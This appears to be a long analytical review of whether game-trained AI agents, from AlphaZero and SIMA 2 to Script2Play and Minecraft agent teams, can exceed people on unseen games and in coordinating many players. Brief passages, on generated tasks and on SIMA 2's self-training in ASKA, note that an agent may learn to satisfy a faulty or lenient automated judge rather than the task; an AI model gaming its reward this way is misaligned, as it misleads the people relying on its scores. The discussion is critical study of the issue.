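Studies of AlphaZero's network suggest that self-play in chess produces something more general than a large stock of tricks, though the failures in Go might suggest otherwise. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the network's internal activity came to correspond to many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev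 and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with a sequence it rejected. Let *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ be the lists of numbers in one layer of the network after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected sequences. The concept is a list of numbers *v*, as close to all zeros as possible, such that

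*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

The preferred plan always has at least as much of the concept as the rejected one, unless the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. In that case, the preferred plan has at most as much of the concept as the rejected one.

Many directions found this way are meaningless or apply to a single position. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes how the researchers filtered them out. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version that chose the same move as the final one less than 20% of the time. They trained this version on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. This teaching step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

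The novelty test used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. A concept passed only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The test can show that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but not that no person has ever thought of it.

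Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and were tested again. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the enemy king by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its play than before. Four people are a small sample, and the test measured agreement with AlphaZero on selected positions rather than games won. Still, players at this level would be unlikely to improve by studying mere tricks.

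The study gives good reason to think that self-play can discover useful ideas missing from human play. It also suggests that people can learn at least some of these ideas, which would raise the human limit and rule out the strongest grade of "beyond human" for them. Each concept is a direction in a network that accepts only chess positions, so AlphaZero cannot apply an idea such as regrouping outside chess, though grandmasters may be able to.

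### The optimistic argument

Several researchers nevertheless expect learning from practice to take agents beyond people much more widely. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that agents will surpass what human data can teach by learning mainly from their own experience. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that such an intelligence would have to keep producing things that are both new to people and possible for people to learn from. Applied to game-trained agents, this line of thought gives an argument like the following:

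1. Practice removes the human limit, because an agent that learns from results need not stop where people do.
2. Games supply practically unlimited practice.
3. General skill accumulates over many different games.
4. So an agent with enough practice will exceed people on tasks it has never seen.

KataGo complicates the claim that practice removes the human limit, because even after a vast number of games it makes mistakes that amateurs can avoid. One reply is that people have blind spots too, and an agent can beat the best of them without being perfect. The Generals.io agent supports this reply, since it won nearly three quarters of its games against the top two players despite losing 85. The claim is reasonable for tasks the agent has practised, against the kinds of opponents it is likely to meet.

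Game training can supply unlimited practice, but with limited variety. AdA, a successor to the agent of Stooke and colleagues, trained in a world with 25 billion task variants. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless estimate that it stopped showing much that was new after about a month, because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was too small. They argue that both can grow. Language models could pick out interesting tasks, and networks trained on video could generate whole simulated worlds. They write that this may lead to agents with "superhuman adaptability across a wide range of previously unseen tasks", which is almost exactly the claim at issue, but they offer it only as a possibility. Training on generated tasks would also require a reliable way to score them, or the agent would learn to satisfy a faulty score.

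A more basic problem for the idea that skill accumulates across games is that the clearest superhuman agents learned one game per network. Hughes and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's kind of self-play "cannot by itself help us to discover new science or technology" that combines insights from several fields, and Togelius doubts that today's language models can even cope with unfamiliar games. AdA is better evidence for accumulation, because it gradually became able to do more tasks that were held out of its training. For wider abilities, Hughes and colleagues would combine open-ended practice with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad human data. That could well work, but if most of the breadth comes from the foundation model, the attribution condition becomes harder to meet.

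Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Practice might take an agent above *H*(*x*) on its training tasks and improve its scores on every new task, but those scores could still level off below those of the best people. Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, not that every open-ended system becomes superhuman. AlphaGo was open-ended by their definition, because its successive versions kept surprising experts who had studied the earlier ones, yet it could only play Go.

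A moderately capable agent could plausibly beat people at a truly new task if both get a single attempt, since neither has practised it. But the human limit is what people can do with ample time, which they can use to practise, while an agent tested zero-shot gets no practice. If the agent also practises, it may well win, but the task is then part of its training. This was the case for AlphaTensor, which used AlphaZero's method to find faster ways to multiply matrices.

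## How far trained skill carries to larger problems and unfamiliar games

An agent that is better than people at its training tasks may lose that advantage when the task changes. The usual measure of the loss is the *generalisation gap*, the agent's average score on its training tasks minus its average score on test tasks. If *S* is the set of test tasks, the gap is

*V*(*g*, *T*) − *V*(*g*, *S*)

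where each term is the average over the whole set. A small gap is no achievement by itself, because an agent that fails at everything has a gap of zero.

Suppose the best human average is the same, *H*, on both sets of tasks. Then the agent beats people on the new tasks only if

*V*(*g*, *T*) − *H* > *V*(*g*, *T*) − *V*(*g*, *S*)

If the human score *H* is the same on the training tasks and the new ones, an agent stays ahead of people only if its lead in training is larger than its generalisation gap. If *H* is 100, an agent that scores 130 in training and loses 20 points on new tasks is still ahead, but one that loses 40 is not. An agent that only reached human level in training would have to do better on the new tasks than on those it practised. In practice, *H* will differ between the two sets, and an agent could also come out ahead because people find the new tasks much harder. But an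 agent with a large lead and a small gap is the most obvious candidate for outperforming people on new tasks.

So far, single-game agents such as AlphaZero have the clearest leads over humans. The evidence below runs roughly from the smallest changes of task to the largest.

### New levels and layouts

For years, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same levels used to train them, so a high score could come from memory. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, instead tested agents on new levels of CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. The player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Agents trained on few levels did far better on those levels than on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but some of it remained even at 16,000. Because the coin always lay at the far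 end, the test could not show whether the agents were looking for the coin or just running to the right.

New levels seem to be less of an obstacle when the training data is very broad. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained one network to imitate 40,000 hours of recorded play from more than 1,000 games. Some of their test games have fixed layouts, which the network may have partly memorised, while others generate a new layout each time. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two kinds, but they ran only 15 attempts per game, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

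A narrowly trained agent can fail after a much smaller change. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) used a game in which two players try to get four in a row on a seven-by-seven board with a brick blocking one square. If neither does so before the board fills up, the second player wins. The first player can always win with perfect play. They trained an AlphaZero-style agent for two weeks with the brick in the centre, then moved the brick one square diagonally. The agent could win as first player on the training board but not on the new one. Search programs without a trained network could win on both.

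The agent also searches before each move, but it still failed with some brick positions when Tan and Motani raised the number of search steps above the 100 used in training. This is probably because the network received the same map of the brick's location in every training game, so it could not learn what difference the brick makes. Its suggestions then steered the search towards moves that suited the training board. Training with at least two brick positions helped, and more variety helped further.

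This result suggests that training has to vary whatever will change later. Millions more games with the brick in the centre would probably have taught the agent little about a brick elsewhere. Similarly, designing thousands of bridges in a game with one kind of soil would not teach an agent to take the soil into account.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, compared a game-trained agent with its own base model on new levels, as the attribution condition requires. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, with reinforcement learning on five levels of Super Mario Land. The reward at each turn was the distance Mario had moved forward. When play began at the start of each of those levels, average progress rose from 270 to 1,512 units, out of a possible 2,316. GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model, reached 310.

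The gains were far smaller in the tests of generalisation:

| Test | Average improvement over the base model |
|---|---|
| Training levels, from the start | about 460% |
| Training levels, from situations the researchers chose | 32.2% |
| Five other levels of the same game, from chosen situations | 41.5% |
| All 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., from the start | 23.1% |

The first two rows both cover levels the agent had practised, yet its improvement falls from about 460% when it plays from the start to 32% when it plays from chosen situations. These figures are not directly comparable, but much of the skill may have depended on reaching familiar situations by a familiar route. The agent also improved by at least 32% on levels it had not practised, so some of what it learned was about the game in general.

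The other levels were excluded only from the reinforcement learning. Before that stage, Shi and colleagues trained the model on about 5,000 frames from walkthrough videos that covered all ten levels, with descriptions and moves written by another AI model. This first stage did not improve the agent's progress by itself, so it probably explains little of the gain. Super Mario Bros. is a cleaner test, and the improvement there supports crediting the gain to the game training. It does not show that the agent plays better than humans, because Shi and colleagues report no human scores and the agent is still weak, at only 23% above a weak base model.

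### Larger and harder instances

Tan and Motani moved the brick but kept the board the same size. Their network could not have played on a larger board, because it takes in a seven-by-seven grid and outputs one number for each of the 49 squares. They cite Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021), who combined AlphaZero with a graph neural network. This kind of network treats a board as a set of connected points, so it can handle boards of different sizes.

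An agent that can take a larger problem as input may still solve it poorly. Larger problems can contain things that small ones lack, such as the additional levels in the attacker-defender game, and a longer bridge may fail in ways that a short one cannot.

Difficulty can also increase without any change in size. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones. The models solved many of the hard puzzles even when fine-tuned only on very easy ones, but they did no better on the hard puzzles than before fine-tuning. The skill probably came from their original training, which included many chess games. Without a test of the base model, the result would have looked like generalisation from easy puzzles to hard ones.

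In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models on puzzles with four, five or six objects. Two players sit on opposite sides of a table and must put each object in the correct one of four bins. Each player knows only some of the clues and can reach only part of the table, so in principle they have to exchange information. A planning program supplied the example solutions for training.

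One trained Llama 3 8B model with written reasoning solved 30% of new puzzles of the same sizes when the players could both ask for and offer clues. Its success rate rose to 70% when a separate program checked each proposed move against the rules and known clues and rejected bad ones. Some of the combined system's success therefore came from the checker, which applies the same logic to any number of objects. Researchers testing whether the model's skill extends to larger puzzles would need to report results with and without the checker.

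A high score on small puzzles may also come from something other than the intended skill. Some of the models that could not communicate at all still solved more than 81% of the puzzles, which Peng and colleagues attribute to guessing and memorised patterns of moves. If the game rejects each wrong placement at once, guessing remains practical at almost any puzzle size, because a player needs at most four tries to place each object in one of four bins. This holds even though eight objects can go into the bins in 65,536 ways, 16 times as many as six objects can.

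Peng and colleagues also had 30 people play alongside the models, in puzzles with up to eight objects, two more than any in training. People needed about as many steps with silent partners as with talkative ones, but found the silent ones more confusing. This difference does not appear in step counts, but it would matter a great deal to anyone taking orders from an agent.

### New goals and rules

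Stooke and colleagues tested their agent on new goals as well as new layouts. It earned some reward on every held-out evaluation task that people could complete, but an agent can earn some reward by satisfying its goal only briefly. Restricting the claim to tasks that people can complete makes sense for a test of breadth, but it leaves out the tasks needed to test whether an agent can exceed human ability.

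AdA, its successor, had several attempts at each unfamiliar task in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), which measured how quickly it improved. Its weights stayed fixed after training, but it could remember earlier attempts and use them to work out the rules. It adapted about as quickly as people did. Measuring adaptation partly overcomes the disadvantage of zero-shot testing. But adapting as fast as people doesn't show that an agent reaches a better final result, and AdA's tasks all came from one kind of simulated world. An agent that adapts as AdA does would be a stronger candidate for the claim if it kept improving after people had stopped.

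### SIMA 2

SIMA 2 had to handle unfamiliar graphics, menus and rules at the same time. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games: Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Space Engineers, Valheim and Wobbly Life. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would, with no access to the game's internal data. It learned from recordings of human play and from a smaller set of examples to which a Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. The smaller set taught it to connect conversation with action.

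To find tasks for the reinforcement learning that followed, the SIMA Team asked people to explore from random points in the games and suggest things to do. It also searched recordings for moments when a player had completed something, and turned those into tasks. The team removed tasks that a human could not finish in time. This avoided wasting training on tasks that were too hard, but it also meant that SIMA 2 received no reward for discovering how to do something that no human player could do. It might still learn to do the remaining tasks faster or more reliably than people.

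In its training games, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the average success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to that of experienced players working under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people sometimes failed because they weren't paying attention or the connection was slow. People did better without the limits. SIMA 2 was weakest at combat and gathering resources.

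The SIMA Team kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of SIMA 2's training for its main test of generalisation. ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village, entered early access in June 2024, so Gemini's original training is less likely to have included much about it. For Minecraft, the team used 50 kinds of task from the existing MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 starting arrangements. Gemini's original training certainly included a lot about Minecraft, and the team chose the game partly to find out whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge.

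SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 32% of 25 sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team could use only first attempts because people learned the games within two or three tasks.

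These are very low baselines. The SIMA Team describes SIMA 2 as approaching them, which means it failed at most tasks in both games. The generalisation gap is therefore large, since SIMA 2 was close to experienced players in familiar games but no better than complete beginners in unfamiliar ones. The team also warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. If so, a longer time limit would help people more than the agent.

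Two informal tests took SIMA 2 further from its training games. In The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions throughout. It worked out from on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the device. SIMA 2 could also find its way to objects in photorealistic scenes created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Both tests show that it can follow directions in unfamiliar surroundings, which is much easier than deciding what to do there.

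#### Practice without human examples

SIMA 2 came closest to outperforming people after it had trained itself in ASKA. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the recordings and scored each from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on these scored attempts, without human demonstrations.

SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. With tasks from the Gemini model, it also learned to use ASKA's unusual crafting menu and built a shelter within an hour.

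Three things weaken the comparison with people. SIMA 2 had already trained on ASKA by this point. The tasks were simple, such as gathering berries or opening a menu, and any experienced player can complete them. The score that put SIMA 2 ahead came from the same Gemini-based judge that had supplied its training reward. The judge also gave lower scores for unnecessary actions, so a person who wandered about before picking up the berries would lose points. SIMA 2 may simply have learned to act in ways that this judge scores highly.

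The method is more promising than this one result because it doesn't depend on human play, which limited the earlier training. In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes generated by Genie 3 and then did better on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. But the Gemini model that set the tasks aimed for ones that seemed achievable, and the judge could reward only the successes it could detect. Training on tasks beyond human ability would require replacing both with something like a verifier.

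Game training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the base model, by 15% on a test of competition mathematics, 20% on advanced science questions and 8% on programming. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest, but planning a bridge might draw on those abilities. Such losses are not inevitable, since Shi and colleagues found almost no change on general tests after training their Mario agent.

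### Which skills carry over to unseen games

*Game-TARS* used training data from more than 500 games, far more than SIMA 2. It gives the clearest evidence that training on some games can help in others. Adding data from other games raised the agent's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding general images, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. But Minecraft was also a training game, so this improvement is on a familiar task.

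The unseen tests included four browser games, and the agent beat the best newcomer in a jumping game and a flying game. That baseline was weak, and the researchers also paused the games while the agent worked out its next action, although two of the four games were scored over just 20 seconds of play. The pause is reasonable for testing whether the agent understands a game, but it removes much of the difficulty that human players face, because they have to think and react at once.

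NitroGen's results suggest that earlier game training helps least with whatever is distinctive about a new task. Magne and colleagues trained the network with one game left out, fine-tuned it on that game, and compared it with an identical network trained on that game alone. In an action role-playing game, with 30 hours of new data, the earlier training raised success by 52% on combat tasks and 25% on navigation, but by only 5% on tasks involving mechanics peculiar to the game. The average gain was 25% in this game and 10% in another whose style was rarer in the training data. These are relative improvements after practice, so they support the weaker claim that game training speeds up later learning.

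*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea more directly. A language model wrote small games, each designed to train a particular skill, and a program to play each one. The program could read every object's exact position from the game's internal data, but had to act through the keyboard and mouse. A small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, then learned to imitate the successful runs from the screen image alone. The resulting agent, Script2Play, trained on about 150 hours of such play in Minecraft and Roblox.

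Liu and colleagues tested it zero-shot on five games from OmniGameArena, a benchmark built with a different game engine. They compared it with general-purpose models and with agents trained on recordings of people, including NitroGen, Open-P2P and GameScaling. The games paused while the agents chose their actions. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Game training | Mean score on five unseen games |
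|---|---|---|
| Script2Play | 150 hours of play by programs | 0.640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | not given | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 0.463 |
| GameScaling, largest version | 1,600 hours of human play | 0.361 |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of human play | 0.064 |
| Open-P2P | over 8,300 hours of human play | 0.037 |

NitroGen, the most extensively trained agent, scored near the bottom. Its inability to follow written instructions probably explains part of its low score, but the table still shows that the amount of play in training is a poor guide to performance in a new game. There is fairly strong evidence that Script2Play's success comes from its training. Liu and colleagues don't list a score for its exact base model, but a model from the same family with nearly 100 times as many parameters scored only 0.106 without that training.

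To find out what carried over, Liu and colleagues trained separate agents on different combinations of skills. They then tested each agent on a shooting game, an obstacle course and a game about dodging danger.

| Skills in training | Shooting | Obstacle course | Dodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Running and jumping | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
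| Combat and dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 |
| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 |
| None (random actions) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

An agent that had not practised combat scored zero at shooting, and the pattern was almost the same in the other two games. Training on more skills could even hurt performance, as agents that had practised running and jumping kept moving forward in the dodging game and fell sooner. Another version, built on a different base model and trained only in Minecraft, averaged 0.028 across the five unseen games, about the same as acting at random.

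In these experiments, the agents transferred skills they had practised to new surroundings but did not develop skills they lacked. This counts against the assumption that general skill accumulates over many games. If the same pattern held at a larger scale, an agent could direct ten thousand players only if it had already practised the necessary skills in training. But Script2Play is a very small model that sees one frame at a time and has no memory. A larger agent might combine skills in ways that Script2Play cannot.

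Even the success in new surroundings needs some qualification, because Liu and colleagues chose the mix of skills partly by looking at what public benchmarks require. The test games were absent from training, but their general demands were broadly known. A designer with that knowledge can train an agent on the relevant skills, making a new game quite similar to what it has already practised.

The programs that served as teachers can aim and find routes using information that a person could only estimate from the screen, so an agent that copies them need not inherit human limits. In Minecraft, copying the programs gave success rates 10 to 18 percentage points higher on tasks held out of training than copying the same amount of human play. But someone first has to write a program that can do the task, and a program that could design a bridge beyond human ability would already have solved the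 problem.

Liu and colleagues don't report human scores for the unseen games. Script2Play got a perfect 1.000 in one of them, so a human expert could at best have tied it there.

### The objection that AI fails at unseen games

Togelius and his colleagues predicted in 2026 that language models would almost certainly fail at unfamiliar games. The results with separate skills fit this prediction surprisingly well, since an agent missing a skill usually performed near the level of random play. The performance of general-purpose models in Super Mario Land also fits it, with GPT-5.4 covering only about 13% of the average level. Lack of information can hardly be the main difficulty there, since the game is decades old and many guides to it exist.

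The strongest counterexample to the objection that models fail at unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a model works out the rules and aims of new games. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The best score with the standard harness has since passed 80%. The 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores suggests that the objection may still hold for a model working without a good harness.

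The objection is also stronger for some kinds of game than for others. ARC-AGI-3 sets no limit on how long a model can think between moves, whereas Super Mario Land depends on judging distances and timing jumps. On OmniGameArena, GPT-5.5 scored 0.720 in a room-escape game but 0.133 on the obstacle course, even though both games paused while it thought. General-purpose models seem to be much better at working out what a game requires than at controlling a character precisely.

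General-purpose models' weakness at acting in 3D worlds may be shrinking fast. In 2025, Gemini models that had not been trained to play games managed at most 7% of tasks in SIMA 2's training games, and the SIMA Team concluded that skill at acting in 3D worlds does not emerge from training on text and images. A year later, Liu and colleagues gave newer general-purpose models a set of Minecraft tasks. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded at 82.7% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 74.3%, both ahead of Script2Play, which had trained in Minecraft and succeeded at 69.6%. The figures don't measure the rate of progress, because the two sets of tasks are different, but they cast doubt on the SIMA Team's conclusion.

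None of this makes the models superhuman at new games, and ARC-AGI-3 could not show superhuman skill because its scores are capped. An uncapped comparison could count the actions needed by the models and by the best human players, after giving those players time to practise on similar games.

It is also unclear whether game training contributed to these scores. Liu and colleagues list no game data for the commercial models, which could mean that the developers used none or that they have not disclosed it. GPT-6 Astra's score might come from practice in thousands of generated games, general reasoning skill, or both, and outsiders have no version without game training to compare it with.

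## Coordinating very many players

An agent that has only practised with a handful of others could know a game thoroughly and still be unprepared to direct ten thousand people in it. Moving from a small group to a huge one is an example of *size extrapolation*, which means training on small instances of a problem and testing on larger ones. A bigger group is harder to handle than a bigger map, because each extra player makes decisions that affect the rest.

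The difficulty depends on what the agent coordinates. AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent each moved a whole army. Game units have no aims of their own and carry out every order immediately, so the controller only has to choose the right orders. When many copies of an agent cooperate, each sees its own surroundings and makes its own decisions, but they can share one goal and the same weights, which makes them fairly predictable to each other. People are much harder to coordinate because they misread orders, ignore them, log off or change sides, and no agent can alter their goals by adjusting a reward. The ten-thousand-player task involves directing people, but nearly all the experiments so far involve units or copies, so even the best results support the claim only indirectly.

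### Why numbers matter

If each player can choose from ten actions at each moment, two players have 100 possible joint actions, five have 100,000, and a hundred have 10^100. A controller could compare all the combinations for five players, but no computer could do so for a hundred.

The problem is smaller than this calculation implies when players barely affect one another. If a hundred miners work in separate tunnels, the controller can choose the best of ten actions for each miner in turn, evaluating only 1,000 options in total. It has to consider combinations only where choices interact, for example when several miners need the same lift.

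Communication grows more slowly than joint actions but can still overwhelm a group. Among *n* players there are

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs who might need to talk. Four players make 6 pairs, a thousand make 499,500 and ten thousand make almost 50 million. Human organisations avoid most of these conversations by arranging people in layers. If every leader directs ten people, 1,111 leaders in four layers can direct ten thousand players through 11,110 links. The price is that a report from the front line has to pass through three other leaders before it reaches the top, and each of them may delay or distort it.

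AI teams face a similar choice. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that the number of communication channels can grow with the square of the team's size if everyone talks to everyone, but only in proportion to its size if all messages go through one coordinator. The coordinator can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole team may fail.

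### How a policy trained with few players can run with many

A policy trained with five players may be unable to take in information about a thousand, just as the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe network accepts only one size of board. Researchers have several ways around this, which they often combine.

The simplest method is to share weights. Researchers train a single policy and give every player a copy, instead of training one large network to output everybody's actions. Each copy receives only its own player's observations and chooses only that player's action. If each player has ten possible actions, each copy compares ten options, however many players there are. Adding a player means running another copy, without further training.

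Each copy still has to take account of a varying number of neighbours. With *attention*, the network gives each neighbour *j* a relevance score *s*ⱼ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

It also represents each neighbour as a list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of these lists. The sum has the same length for 4 neighbours as for 400, so the rest of the policy works without changes for any number of neighbours.

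Attention may be much less useful with 400 neighbours, though. Suppose one neighbour is under attack and scores 3, while all the others score 0. Among 4 neighbours, the one under attack gets 87% of the weight. Among 400, it gets less than 5%, because the other 399 share the rest. Restricting attention to the nearest few players avoids this, but the agent then misses anything important that happens further away.

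*Mean-field learning*, which Yang, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), replaces the neighbours by their average action. Let *Q* be the total future reward that a player can expect. Normally *Q* depends on the situation *s*, the player's own action *a* and the actions of all *m* neighbours. Mean-field learning uses the approximation

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ) ≈ *Q*(*s*, *a*, *ā*)

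where *ā* lists the share of neighbours taking each action. If 15 of 20 neighbours advance and 5 retreat, the shares are 75% and 25%. With ten possible actions, 20 neighbours have 10^20 combinations, but *ā* contains only ten numbers. A crowd of 2,000 neighbours, of whom 1,500 advance, produces exactly the same *ā*, so the policy can accept it without any change.

This approximation can work because each neighbour's action equals the average plus a deviation, and the deviations add up to zero. If each neighbour affects the player separately, and small changes in behaviour have small effects, the effects of the deviations nearly cancel out and leave only a minor error. The approximation is therefore good when no single neighbour matters much, but bad when the outcome depends on one player, such as the only one with the key to a gate.

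Yang and colleagues both trained and tested the method in battles between two armies of 64. Their results show that it helps with many players, but not that training with a few players would prepare it for games with many.

#### When the crowd changes the task

Larger crowds can cause congestion. Suppose a narrow bridge lets 50 players cross per minute. If 75% of 20 neighbours head for it, all 15 cross quickly. If 75% of 2,000 do, 1,500 players block it. The average action is the same in both cases, so a policy trained in the small group would also send the large crowd to the bridge. Including the number of neighbours in the policy's input helps only if that number varied enough in training for the policy to learn its effect.

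Large groups also need roles that small ones don't. Five players can share supplies by meeting up, but ten thousand need some players to plan deliveries, carry messages and direct traffic. Running more copies of a policy does not add skills the policy lacks. The small Script2Play agents illustrate this problem, since they scored close to zero when a new game required a skill missing from their training.

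Limited communication also makes coordination harder. If players can only hear others within ten steps, five players in one room hear everything. But on a map a thousand steps wide, news of an attack has to pass through about a hundred players to cross the map, and it may be out of date when it arrives.

#### Trained on few, tested on many

Under favourable conditions, a policy shared by simulated robots can work with far more robots than it was trained with. For *PRIMAL* (2019), Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues trained a policy with eight robots at a time and then ran it with as many as 1,024. Each robot saw only the grid squares around it and had to reach its own destination without collisions. Almost all the robots could do this on open maps. Success fell sharply among dense obstacles, where robots have to step aside for each other in narrow passages, and programs that planned all the routes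 centrally did better there.

Later policies have run with far larger groups. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2025) reports that a policy trained on groups of a few dozen agents was run with up to a million in one environment.

These are impressive cases of size extrapolation, but the robots' task is unusually easy to scale up. Each robot has its own destination and the same simple role, and most affect only their immediate neighbours. Ten thousand players pursuing one objective would instead have to divide the work. Human capability in route planning is also high, because people can use planning software.

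### Small teams that outplayed people

Game-trained agents first beat people at teamwork in much smaller groups. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two on newly generated maps. In a tournament with 40 people, the agents won more often than strong human players. People who played alongside the agents rated them as more collaborative than human teammates. The agents handled new maps, but the rules, goal and team size stayed the same.

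OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each of its five characters was controlled by a copy of the same network. Training at first rewarded each copy largely for its own success and later increasingly for the team's. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. The matches used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. All five copies also received nearly the same information, so they had little need to communicate.

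The ten-thousand-player claim requires an agent to surpass the best human team, not just the best individual. OpenAI Five did this, but at a game it had practised for ten months, with the same five positions in every match. Nobody could have used it to run an organisation in which most members see different things and do different jobs.

### Language-model teams in Minecraft

Language models let agents work together without first being trained for teamwork, because they can discuss a plan in ordinary language. The AI company Altera tried this on a large scale in *Project Sid* (2024). It put 30 agents at a time in a Minecraft village for 20 minutes, with identical personalities and the shared goal of creating an efficient village. The agents took on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and mostly acted accordingly. When Altera removed the component that tracked other agents'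 goals, the roles became more alike and no longer lasted.

This is some evidence against the worry about new roles, since agents with broad knowledge can adopt a role that nobody trained them for. But Altera measured how varied the roles were and did not measure whether villages with more varied roles produced more. Agents could do as well on this measure just by calling themselves blacksmiths and crafting different objects.

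Altera also found that a written rule can coordinate agents without a separate conversation between each pair. In another experiment, a rule required 25 agents to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest, and on average they did. In one run, they voted to lower the tax to between 5% and 10%, and then paid about 9%.

The larger runs of *Project Sid* provide little evidence about coordination. With more than 1,000 agents, the server could not keep up and some agents stopped responding at times. Altera therefore based its large-scale analysis on a single run with 500 agents, of whom 200 lived in six towns and the rest in the countryside. Altera tracked how topics of conversation and a parody religion spread among them, but the agents had no common objective and so could not succeed or fail as a group. Altera adds that its agents had poor spatial reasoning and were weak at building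 structures together.

*Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) measured success with MineCollab, a benchmark in which teams of agents cook meals, craft objects and construct buildings from blueprints. Ingredients, recipes or tools are divided between the agents so that they have to cooperate. Success at cooking and crafting fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five, even though much of the work can be done in parallel. Agents made the same dish twice, competed for the same furnace and, in the building tasks, knocked down walls that others had just put up. Success fell by a further 15% or more when agents had to explain a detailed plan to each other.

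The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but the benchmark is still relevant because it includes a direct test of game training. White and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate successful runs by a model with nearly nine times as many parameters, then tested it on other recipes and blueprints.

| Task | Small model before training | After training | The larger model it imitated |
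|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Cooking | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Construction | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The trained model did better than its base model on all three kinds of task, which satisfies the attribution condition. In crafting, it also beat the model it had learned from, probably because it was trained only on successful attempts. But it failed at most crafting and cooking tasks, and the teams never had more than five members.

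#### Four agents and a dragon

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes an October 2026 run in which four copies of the model shared a long task. They received one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour in the chat, and within a minute another answered with a different plan. The four soon settled into roles, with one gathering food, one looking for diamonds, one making tools and one preparing a portal to the next part of the game.

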